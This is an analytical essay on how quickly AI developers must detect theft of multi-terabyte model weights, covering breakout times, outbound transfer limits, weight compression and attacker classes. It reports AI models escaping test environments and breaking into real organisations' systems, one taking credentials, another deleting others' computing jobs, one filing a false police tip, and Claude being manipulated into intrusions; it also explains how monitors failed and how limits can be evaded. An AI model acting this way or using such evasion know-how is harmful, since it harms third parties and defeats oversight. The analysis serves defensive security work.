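CrowdStrike's 1-10-60 rule, a widely quoted target for defenders, is that the best organisations notice an intrusion within one minute, work out what it is within ten and remove the intruder within sixty. The aim is to remove intruders before they move to other machines, while they are easier to contain and have less data within reach. In the 2019 survey, 95% of respondents could not get close to these times.

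Attackers have since become faster than the target. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that criminal groups had an average breakout time of 29 minutes in 2025. This was 65% faster than the year before, which implies a 2024 average of about 48 minutes. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds. If a team took an hour to eject an intruder with the average breakout time, the intruder would have 31 minutes on other machines. In one intrusion, data theft began within four minutes, when a team on schedule would still have been investigating the alert.

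The target still works fairly well for large files. If that thief had been copying the 2 TB file at 1 gigabit per second, a team that cut the connection at the one-hour mark would have lost 0.42 TB, or about a fifth of it. But at 10 gigabits per second, the whole file would have left by the 31st minute.

Most attackers also start stealing data later than this one did. In Palo Alto Networks' 2025 cases, 22% of thefts began within an hour of the break-in. A team that always met the target would have removed the attackers in the other 78% before they copied anything.

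Meeting the target every time is difficult, and the first minute is probably the hardest part. Timing starts when the intruder gets in, when they may have done nothing except log in with a valid password. Compromised identities, which include stolen and guessed passwords, were the root cause of 67% of Sophos's 2025 cases.

### Automatic cut-off and its price

A defender can reduce response latency to seconds by letting software cut the connection as soon as it raises an alert. In the worked timeline, this would have saved the 0.45 TB that left between the alert at 11:00 and the cut at noon. The attacker would still have taken the 0.9 TB that left before the alert, because automatic cut-off does not shorten detection latency.

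Software that cuts off suspected theft can also interrupt legitimate work. Suppose a company makes 10,000 large legitimate transfers a day and its software wrongly flags 0.1% of them as theft. The software would cut off 10 legitimate transfers a day, or 3,650 a year. If there is also one real theft a year, and the software always catches it, only one in 3,651 cut-offs stops a theft.

To limit false cut-offs to one a month, the software could misjudge only about one transfer in 300,000. This usually means requiring stronger evidence before cutting a connection, so the software detects real thefts later or misses some.

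Whether the price is worth paying depends on what the company is protecting. If each false cut-off costs $100 in lost time, the company in the example loses $365,000 a year. That would be cheap protection for a file worth hundreds of millions of dollars, if a theft is reasonably likely and a human would have responded too late. But if the software stopped only one theft in a century, stopping it would cost $36.5 million, which is far too much to protect ordinary office documents. Some interruptions also cost much more than $100, such as blocking medical scans that a surgeon is waiting for.

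The software can instead pause a suspicious transfer until a person has looked at it. Reviewing ten alarms a day, at 10 minutes each, takes an analyst less than two hours. But unless an analyst is available around the clock, a legitimate transfer paused on Friday evening will not resume until Monday. Analysts who see thousands of false alarms for every real one may also start approving transfers without checking them.

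Interrupting work because of a false alarm is easier to accept when the work can be restarted. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier (a program that sorts actions into categories) that monitors AI models during tests. If a model tries to break out of the test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. After a false alarm, the company can usually rerun the test.

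### AI on both sides

AI can speed up attacks, but it is unclear how much it has done so in practice. Unit 42 simulated an attack with AI and reached exfiltration in only 25 minutes. Firms that investigated real intrusions in 2025 saw far less effect from AI. Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI, and attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to basic human and organisational failures. Sophos's responders found one incontrovertible case of an attacker using generative AI, a deepfake video that the recipient promptly reported.

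CrowdStrike gives AI a larger role, linking the shorter breakout times to it and counting 89% more activity by attackers who use it. But attacks can also speed up without AI. In Mandiant's cases, the median time for one criminal group to hand its access to another fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Mandiant attributes the drop to the first group increasingly installing the second group's tools during the break-in.

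Sophos's single case is not strong evidence that attackers rarely use AI, because its investigators say they can hardly ever prove that AI wrote a phishing email. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes a 2025 operation in which attackers manipulated Claude into carrying out intrusions with minimal human oversight. Anthropic could see the attackers' requests to the model, but an investigator with only a victim's logs might not have known that AI was involved.

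The assessments by Mandiant and Sophos also describe 2025, and the situation has since changed. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw. According to Anthropic, the models then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident shows that AI models can break into a real organisation's systems, but not how often criminals use them to do so.

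AI can help a thief get in and find the right file sooner, but it does not speed up the victim's network connection, so faster attacks mainly shorten the time before copying starts. A defender who relies on catching intruders early therefore loses more from AI than one who can detect and stop the transfer.

Defenders can use automation to judge evidence faster. On 23 July 2026, Anthropic began searching the records of 141,006 test runs for signs that a model had reached the internet, and by the next day it had identified three incidents. Software presumably did most of the sorting, since a person spending one minute on each record would have needed 2,350 hours. The search was much faster than a manual one, but it began only after somebody had decided to look.

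### How quickly AI developers have noticed incidents

Anthropic's models broke into the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests, and the incidents went unnoticed for months. The earliest happened in April, 85 to 114 days before the company discovered them. In the most serious case, the model took login credentials and got access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. Neither of the first two victims Anthropic reached had noticed anything.

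Anthropic thought the test machines had no internet access. It acknowledges that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped it find the problem sooner. As with Equifax's expired certificate, detection did not become more likely as the weeks passed. Once staff looked, they stopped all cybersecurity tests the same day. The tests ran on separate machines with no access to Anthropic's sensitive systems, so the delay doesn't show how long the company would take to notice someone copying its model weights.

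A less serious incident also took weeks to come to light. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on randomly selected web pages (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). It filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder (Anderson, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). Anthropic told the police on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026). The 81 days between those dates include the time Anthropic took to find the tip and the time it took to report it. The police said that a two-month delay in finding and reporting the tip was unacceptable.

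Cathedral, a security startup, entered Anthropic's business systems while taking part in the company's bug bounty programme, which rewards people for reporting flaws. The intrusion became public in October 2026. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Cathedral's AI agents gained access through business software that Anthropic used, and reached meeting transcripts, salary details and internal messages in less than 12 hours.

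According to Anthropic, Cathedral first spent days trying and failing to break into the company's own software. The attack was therefore much slower than Unit 42's 25-minute simulation, although both used AI.

Anthropic says its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it shut off access the same day. If "the same day" is counted from the first alert, response latency was less than 24 hours, but an attacker could copy out 10.8 TB in a day at 1 gigabit per second. Detection latency is unknown because the public accounts do not include the times of the agents' entry or the first alert. Anthropic also does not say how much of the activity its monitoring missed.

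Cathedral's agents never accessed the model weights, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Washington Post's reporting. Cathedral says it minimized its access to data, so the intrusion did not test whether Anthropic would notice a very large transfer.

Both companies have an interest in how the intrusion looks. Cathedral sells AI security tools and called its findings a wake-up call for American companies. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the findings and breaking the programme's rules. Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed a draft of Cathedral's report for the Post. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better.

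### What late detection still achieves

A victim who discovers a completed theft can still block the route the intruder used. After Cathedral's intrusion, Anthropic disabled the affected business software until the supplier had confirmed a fix. The victim also has to find whatever the intruder left behind. BRICKSTORM, the backdoor responsible for the longest dwell times in Mandiant's 2025 cases, routinely survives reboots and standard clean-up.

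Removing an intruder who has already copied one model's weights still protects an AI developer's next model, which the intruder could otherwise copy without breaking in again. If the developer finishes a new model every six months, an intruder who stays for 393 days, the average for BRICKSTORM, could copy two or three. If the developer found and removed the intruder a month after the first theft, it would probably lose only one model, which would become less valuable as better ones appeared.

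A company that detects a theft late can also make some stolen data useless. It can change a stolen password, for example, but it has no equivalent way to disable a stolen copy of model weights.

Other organisations benefit if the victim warns them. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, which prompted Anthropic to begin its own review two days later. By 27 July, Anthropic was notifying the organisations its models had broken into. It also gave PyPI's staff technical traces of the malicious package. Within a week of OpenAI's disclosure, at least two organisations had learned of break-ins they had missed.

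Tracing the stolen copy is harder. Sophos could not attribute 84% of its 2025 data exfiltration cases to a known group. Early discovery helps, because many organisations keep logs for only 90 days, and an investigator who starts later may find no record of where the data went. Identifying the thieves does not recover the data. American prosecutors charged four people with the Equifax theft in 2020, more than two years after it ended. By then, anyone who had received the records could have made further copies.

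## How quickly the theft of a multi-terabyte model must be caught

The size of a model's weights depends on how many learned numbers, or parameters, the model has and how many bytes each one takes up. Developers often store a parameter in 16 bits, or two bytes. At that precision, a model with a trillion parameters takes up

1 trillion × 2 bytes = 2 TB,

the same as the file in the worked timeline.

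The same calculation works for models whose weights anyone can download. Llama-3-70B, which Meta released in 2024, has about 70 billion parameters, so it takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. Qwen2-1.5B, a small Chinese model from the same year, takes up about 3 gigabytes. The leading companies' best models are larger, but their exact sizes are secret. Brown and colleagues assume 1.8 trillion parameters, or 3.6 terabytes, for a model like OpenAI's GPT-4 from 2023. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic describes the weights it protects as "multi-terabyte" but gives no figure.

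The copy a thief finds may be smaller than the original. Brown and colleagues note that companies commonly run their models at half or a quarter of full size because it is cheaper. A trillion parameters take up 1 TB at 8 bits each and 500 GB at 4 bits.

### The time available at each speed

A thief probably needs nearly all of a model's weights, so defenders have to detect and stop the theft in about the time the full transfer takes.

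| File | 10 gigabits per second | 1 gigabit | 100 megabits | 10 megabits | 1 megabit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TB | 27 minutes | 4.4 hours | 44 hours | 18.5 days | 185 days |
| 10 TB | 2.2 hours | 22 hours | 9.3 days | 93 days | 2.5 years |

At 10 gigabits per second, a team that met CrowdStrike's one-hour target would prevent the theft of most of the 10 TB file but would be too late to save any of the 2 TB file. At 1 gigabit per second, the team would prevent the theft of most of either file. If a company's analysts work only in office hours, an alert goes unread for 13.8 hours on average, so the company would usually lose the 2 TB file even at 1 gigabit per second.

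At 100 megabits per second, even slow defenders have a chance of stopping the theft of a 2 TB file before it is complete. The companies in CrowdStrike's 2019 survey took an average of 31 hours to contain an incident, which would leave them 13 hours to detect the theft. At 10 megabits per second, they would have more than 17 days.

Data centres need fast connections for ordinary work, so a thief may also have a very fast connection. Developers can limit how much data may leave the systems that hold the weights, which lengthens the transfer but does not speed up detection.

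### How low the limit would have to be

A defender can also divide the file size by the expected detection time to find the outbound rate below which the theft would still be unfinished when it is detected.

| Time until detection | Where the time comes from | Limit for 2 TB | Limit for 10 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.87 hours | Sophos, from theft to detection | 2.4 gigabits per second | 11.9 gigabits per second |
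| 14 days | Mandiant's median dwell time | 13 megabits per second | 66 megabits per second |
| 122 days | Mandiant's median for espionage | 1.5 megabits per second | 7.6 megabits per second |
| 393 days | Average for BRICKSTORM | 0.5 megabits per second | 2.4 megabits per second |

These limits assume that the defender stops the theft as soon as it is detected. Allowing a day for the response barely changes the limit for a 2 TB file when detection takes 14 days, lowering it from 13 megabits per second to 12. But when detection takes 1.87 hours, the limit falls from 2.4 gigabits per second to 172 megabits per second, because the response takes far longer than the detection.

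A transfer limit based on the median dwell time also fails in about half of all cases. About 12% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025 lasted more than six months. To make a 2 TB theft take six months, a defender would have to limit transfers to about 1 megabit per second.

### Whether dwell time is too pessimistic

Dwell time probably overstates how long a developer would take to notice someone copying its weights, because it includes the time before the copying starts. It also covers intrusions anywhere in a company's network, including old machines that nobody monitors, while a developer can keep its weights in a few places and watch those closely.

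Few people have a legitimate reason to open the weights, which makes unusual access easier to recognise. The published history of Anthropic's safety policy (Anthropic, 2026) describes plans from October 2024 to detect access to critical assets automatically and to use fake weight files as bait. Nobody needs a fake file for their work, so an alert about one is unlikely to be a false alarm, and it may come before the thief has found the real file.

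Brown and colleagues add that servers running a model do only one job, so their traffic is more predictable than an ordinary office network's. But they warn that the servers' workload varies a lot, which could hide a thief's activity.

This reasoning assumes that the monitoring works, but AI developers have also had gaps in theirs. A security blogger's summary of Anthropic's August report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes a setting that switched off the company's biological-weapons classifiers for traffic from outside contractors. The same setting stopped the system from recording what the classifiers would have flagged, and nobody noticed for 11 months. In another case, AI agents ran without monitoring on a group of machines with very sensitive resources. Anthropic found out because one agent deleted a large number of other people's computing jobs.

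Neither incident involved copying weights, but a similar fault that disabled the alarms on a file store could let a theft go unnoticed for longer than Mandiant's median of 14 days, or even its median of 122 days for espionage.

The same report gives both a detection time and a response time for a third incident. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic obtained a key that gave them access to its models, including one that had not been generally released. They could use that model for about two weeks. Once Anthropic learned of the access, it contained the incident within 90 minutes. The contractors could only send requests to the models and never reached the weights. If a theft of weights took as long to detect and stop, an attacker could copy an entire 2 TB file at about 13 megabits per second. Almost all of those two weeks would pass before the theft was detected.

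### What a smaller copy does to the time limit

The limits above apply to a thief who copies the file at its original size, but thieves commonly compress data before sending it. Brown and colleagues tested how far a thief could compress model weights if they then used computing power to repair the model.

In their main experiment, they compressed the weights of Qwen2-1.5B to 1.15 bits per parameter and then trained the model further to recover its abilities. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. The further training used a billion tokens (pieces of text, each about as long as a short word), about 0.01% of the number used in the original training. A model that started from random weights scored 25.6% after the same further training, about what guessing would give, so the compressed model's knowledge had survived the compression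 and did not come from the further training.

The researchers call this 16-fold compression, though going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold. How much performance the model lost also depends on the measure. The repaired model was noticeably worse at predicting ordinary web text, with an average error equivalent to choosing among about 40 equally likely tokens instead of 27.

The evidence for larger models is mixed. Qwen2-7B has almost five times as many parameters, and its MMLU score fell from 70.5% to 65.5% with about fivefold compression and to 48.5% with roughly tenfold. It received only a twentieth as much repair training, so the results don't show whether larger models are harder to compress or this one needed more training.

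Brown and colleagues nevertheless think larger models may be easier to compress. When they compressed Llama-3-70B 160-fold, the restored weights were close to the originals, but the team didn't have the resources to test whether the restored model could do anything useful. The abstract's claim that thieves could compress a model up to 100-fold with little loss therefore goes well beyond what the tests of working models showed.

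If 16-fold compression works on a model with trillions of parameters, the time available shrinks by the same factor:

| File after 16-fold compression | 10 gigabits per second | 1 gigabit | 100 megabits | 10 megabits | 1 megabit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 GB (was 2 TB) | 1.7 minutes | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | 11.6 days |
| 625 GB (was 10 TB) | 8.3 minutes | 1.4 hours | 14 hours | 5.8 days | 58 days |

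At 1 gigabit per second, the theft of the smaller model would finish in less than an hour, so meeting the one-hour target would no longer prevent it. To keep the theft from finishing within 14 days, the limit would have to fall from 13 megabits per second to 0.8 megabits per second. For 393 days, it would have to be 29 kilobits per second, even slower than the estimated average rate of the Equifax theft.

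Compression also gives the defender another way to detect the theft, because the thief has to process the whole file on the victim's machines before or during the transfer. This takes computing power and possibly storage. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates leave out this work. If the compression sets off an alarm before much data has left, the defender could have more time than the table shows.

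In another experiment, training a model to make its weights harder to compress increased the compressed size by only 3–10%, which would add less than two minutes to the 17-minute transfer.

### From months to days

Brown and colleagues estimate how long a theft would take from a service with 100 million daily users. In their simple mathematical model, the thief has already reached the unencrypted weights but has to send them out in the service's normal traffic. The researchers assume the thief can use at most one part in 5,000 of that traffic, so the thief's maximum speed depends on what users receive.

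Their highest assumptions give these times for a 3.6 TB model:

| What users receive | Speed available to the thief | Full file | After 32-fold compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.06 megabits per second | 16 years | 188 days |
| Text and images | 2.8 megabits per second | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, images and voice | 56 megabits per second | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| Text, images, voice and video | 2.1 gigabits per second | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

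The paper's claim that compression shortens a theft from months to days applies to the service that sends text and images. Compression shortens the theft from years to months for a text-only service, and from hours to minutes for one that also sends video. Adding voice to text and images shortens the theft about 20-fold, nearly as much as compression does. A developer could therefore gain a lot of time to catch a theft by keeping its most valuable text model on separate machines from the systems that produce audio and video, and tightly limiting how much data can pass between them.

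The last column assumes twice the 16-fold compression used in the main experiment, which the researchers call an extreme level that stresses their method. With 16-fold compression, the theft from the text-and-image service would take 7.4 days instead of 3.7.

The assumed chance of detection, 0.1% per day, also favours the thief. At that rate, detection would take 1,000 days on average, more than twice as long as it took in the BRICKSTORM cases. Brown and colleagues say that the right value depends heavily on the situation, and they expect a thief to be cautious enough to keep the chance of detection low. But they do not estimate how likely different values are, so their results show how much compression could help a thief, but not how likely a theft is to succeed.

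### How low a limit can go in practice

A developer cannot set the limit below what its customers need. In the example of 100 million daily users, each receives about 10 pages of text a day, for a total of 3 TB a day, or an average of 278 megabits per second. A thief who took over all of that traffic could copy a 2 TB file in 16 hours, but users would get no answers, so the developer would soon notice.

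A thief using 10% of the traffic would need 6.7 days to steal the 2 TB file, and one using 1% would need 67 days. Compressing the file 16-fold would cut these times to 10 hours and 4.2 days. A limit on total traffic is therefore most useful if the developer can also stop a thief from using much of that traffic unnoticed.

In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2024) suggested capping the total data that leaves the servers over the model's lifetime. If the cap were smaller than the weights, a thief could never finish copying them over the network, and the developer would not have to detect the theft in time.

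Whether this could work depends on how much the model writes. A rule of thumb from research on training is that a developer gets the most capable model for its computing budget by using about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, so a model with a trillion parameters would train on 20 trillion tokens. Greenblatt expects the developer's best model to process at most 10 to 100 times as many tokens over its lifetime as it trained on, and possibly fewer than it trained on, because heavier use would justify spending more on training a better model.

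Suppose the model processes 20 trillion tokens in use and writes 2 trillion of them. Customers supply the rest, so those tokens never have to leave the data centre. At about four bytes each, the tokens it writes come to 8 TB, four times the size of its 2 TB of weights. But the developer can compress the answers before they leave. Greenblatt thinks an average of 0.1 bits per token is plausible, though very uncertain. All the answers would then fit into 25 GB, about an eightieth of the size of the weights.

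This margin could easily disappear. With 100 times as much use, the answers would total 2.5 TB, more than the weights. If the thief compressed the weights to 125 GB, five times as much use would be enough for the answers to match them. Cheaper models that answer far more questions are harder to protect in this way, because they send out much more data relative to their size.

Greenblatt guessed that the proposal had about a 25% chance of ensuring, at relatively low cost, that nobody could extract the weights without getting past the data centre's physical security. He gave about a 60% chance that compressing answers and limiting uploads would at least be a useful line of defence. He says in the post that he is not a security expert and that no expert had reviewed it. He also made both guesses before Brown and colleagues published their compression results, which make the first outcome less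 likely.

Even a perfect limit would not stop an intruder from using the model on the developer's own machines. Greenblatt considers this less serious than losing the weights, since the developer could still discover the intruder and cut off their access.

### What Anthropic has said about its limits

Anthropic introduced limits on outbound traffic in May 2025. It called them preliminary in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) and expected to lower them over time until it would be very difficult for a thief to copy the weights before being detected, even after significantly compromising its other systems. Its security systems could block unusual traffic that suggested a theft. Anthropic also said it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

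To set the limits, Anthropic had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, which it says improved its detection and response. The limits could therefore lead to a theft being detected sooner, as well as slow the transfer.

Anthropic's later statements are more modest. In February 2026, it wrote that the limits make large thefts "more time-consuming and detectable", but did not say they had become low enough to make theft very difficult. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* still lists the limits among the company's ten main protections. Anthropic removed its caveats about six of the ten from the public version, and readers can't tell whether the outbound limits are one of the six.

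The company was still working on the problem at the end of the year. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve the security of the weights. Amodei said no specific incident had prompted the delay.

Anthropic has never published the limits or the exact size of its models, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take. Secrecy is reasonable, since a thief could use the figures to plan. But the company's expectation can be turned into a rough test. If detection took 14 days, the developer would have to keep a thief below 13 megabits per second to protect a 2 TB model, which is about 5% of the text traffic in the example with 100 million users. If the thief could compress the model 16-fold, the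 limit would drop to 0.3% of that traffic.

### Which attackers would run out of time

The RAND Corporation sorts attackers into five classes by skill and resources. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) lists the budget and duration of an operation for each class. If the defender limits outbound data so tightly that copying the model would take longer than the listed duration, an attacker who keeps to that duration cannot finish.

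RAND gives durations such as "several weeks", so the table assumes a specific length for each to calculate the limits.

| Attacker | Budget up to | Assumed duration | Limit for 2 TB | Limit for 125 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | $1,000 | 5 days | 37 megabits per second | 2.3 megabits per second |
| Professional hackers choosing easy targets | $10,000 | 4 weeks | 6.6 megabits per second | 0.4 megabits per second |
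| Major criminal groups and insiders | $1 million | 4 months | 1.5 megabits per second | 0.1 megabits per second |
| Intelligence agencies, ordinary operations | $10 million | 1 year | 0.5 megabits per second | 0.03 megabits per second |
| The most capable states, top priorities | $1 billion | 3 years | 0.2 megabits per second | 0.01 megabits per second |

Even a fairly loose time limit would outlast amateurs, but this matters little because they are unlikely to reach the weights. Time limits are more useful against criminal groups, which have the skill to get in but want to be paid within months. A government that wants a particular model can keep going, and a defender who relies on a limit also has to find the intruders. According to Dean's list, there are more than 100 ordinary intelligence operations a year worldwide, so developers cannot treat them as rare.

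Anthropic says its protections cover most non-state attackers, but not states that specifically target it or insiders with access to systems that handle the weights. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says no developer of leading AI models can currently stop the most capable states. Anthropic's limits on outbound data may therefore give it more time to catch a theft by a foreign intelligence agency, but the company doesn't claim that this is enough.

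Dean's forecast accompanies *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario about how AI might develop. In the forecast, a developer reaches a given level of weight security if it has a 95% chance of preventing the corresponding class of attacker from stealing its best model in under two months. Copying 2 TB in 60 days requires an average speed of 3.1 megabits per second, so a developer could meet this condition by keeping the thief below that speed, provided the thief could not compress the file or get around the limit.

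A two-month transfer protects the weights only if the developer finds the thief within those two months. A 95% chance of doing so requires about a 5% chance of detection each day. If the daily chance is constant, Mandiant's overall median dwell time of 14 days implies a rate just high enough. With the espionage median of 122 days, the chance of detecting the thief within 60 days would be only 29%. Even the estimate based on the 14-day median is optimistic, because some intrusions are much harder to notice than others.

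In the scenario, China steals the leading American company's best model in early 2027, and the US government finds out within a month. At that point the company's defences are good enough for major criminal groups but not for a state. Dean expects the company to need about a year of top-priority work with the government to protect itself against the most capable states. The scenario assumes the theft, so it isn't evidence that such an operation would work. But the imagined company's position resembles the one Anthropic described in 2026, with protections designed mainly for non-state attackers.

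Dean also points out that limits on outbound data do little to protect the ideas behind a model. The forecast treats the theft of 1 kilobyte of important research notes in a month as serious, while the weights are 2 TB. Dean says stealing the notes takes about a million times less bandwidth, but by those figures it takes two billion times less. Any connection that staff can use for email would carry the notes almost instantly.

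### Theft from many servers at once

A speed limit on each server can fail if the thief controls many servers. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 servers and limits each to 1 megabit per second. A thief who copied a different piece of the file from every server would have a combined speed of 10 gigabits per second. Each server would send only 200 megabytes, but the thief would have the whole 2 TB file in 27 minutes, instead of the 185 days it would take from one server.

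To prevent this, the developer has to limit the total amount of data leaving the data centre. It can still allow short bursts, for example by permitting higher speeds for a few minutes while capping the daily total. The cap determines the minimum length of a long theft, but the bursts have to be much smaller than the compressed file.

The same problem arises when several data centres hold copies. If ten sites each have a limit of 10 megabits per second, a thief who has entered all of them can copy 2 TB in 44 hours, compared with 18.5 days from a single site. Breaking into ten sites is harder than breaking into one, unless they share the same accounts or software. The developer can divide one overall limit among the sites, but customers in different places may all need their share at the same time.

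For Anthropic, some of these sites belong to other companies. Its February 2026 report says customers can use its main models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly. An undated post about Anthropic's safety policy (the RSP), *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argues that a developer's weights can be no more secure than the companies that host them. According to the post, Anthropic probably could not withstand a corporate espionage team inside one of those companies. A limit that the host controlled would not stop such a team.

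Anthropic requires its partners to have equivalent protections. The examples it gave in 2025 include recording access, testing for weaknesses and approving access to models, but not outbound limits, although the list may be incomplete. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company expects protection to become harder as it adds computing power from providers whose security varies.

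Frequently changing the weights might prevent a thief from combining pieces copied at different times. A developer can rearrange the numbers in a model without changing its answers, so a piece copied after a change would not fit one copied before it. If this worked, the thief would have to copy the whole model between two changes. With daily changes, a transfer limit of 100 megabits per second would protect a 2 TB file, since copying it would take 44 hours.

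Brown and colleagues tested this defence and found that an attacker could undo the changes in a single layer with little computing power. Recovering a whole model was much harder in their experiments, so the changes might still delay a thief. But transferring the compressed 125-gigabyte file would take only 2.8 hours at the same speed, so the developer would have to change the weights several times a day.

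### How long stolen weights stay valuable

A slow enough transfer could make a theft less worthwhile even if nobody detected it. If a developer releases a better model every six months, a thief limited to 1 megabit per second would finish copying a 2 TB model at about the time its successor appeared, so a competitor trying to catch up would still be a generation behind. With 16-fold compression, copying would take less than 12 days at that rate, and the limit would have to be about 63 kilobits per second to cause the same six-month delay.

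The delay matters less to someone who wants to misuse the model. Anthropic introduced its stronger protections partly because a thief could run stolen weights without the company's safeguards, for example to get help with biological weapons. A model good enough for this remains dangerous after a better one comes out. Stealing it stops mattering much only when the thief could legally download an equally capable model, or when defences against the misuse have improved.

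A developer may also keep an old model running for years because customers depend on it. In February 2026, Anthropic still offered several older models, some of which needed its stronger protections. A thief can keep copying a model's files as long as they stay on the developer's servers. Removing the files from every connected server would end the theft. If the developer did this after 12 months, a thief limited to 1 megabit per second would have copied at most 3.9 TB, which is less than half of a 10 TB model but more than the whole of a 2 TB one.
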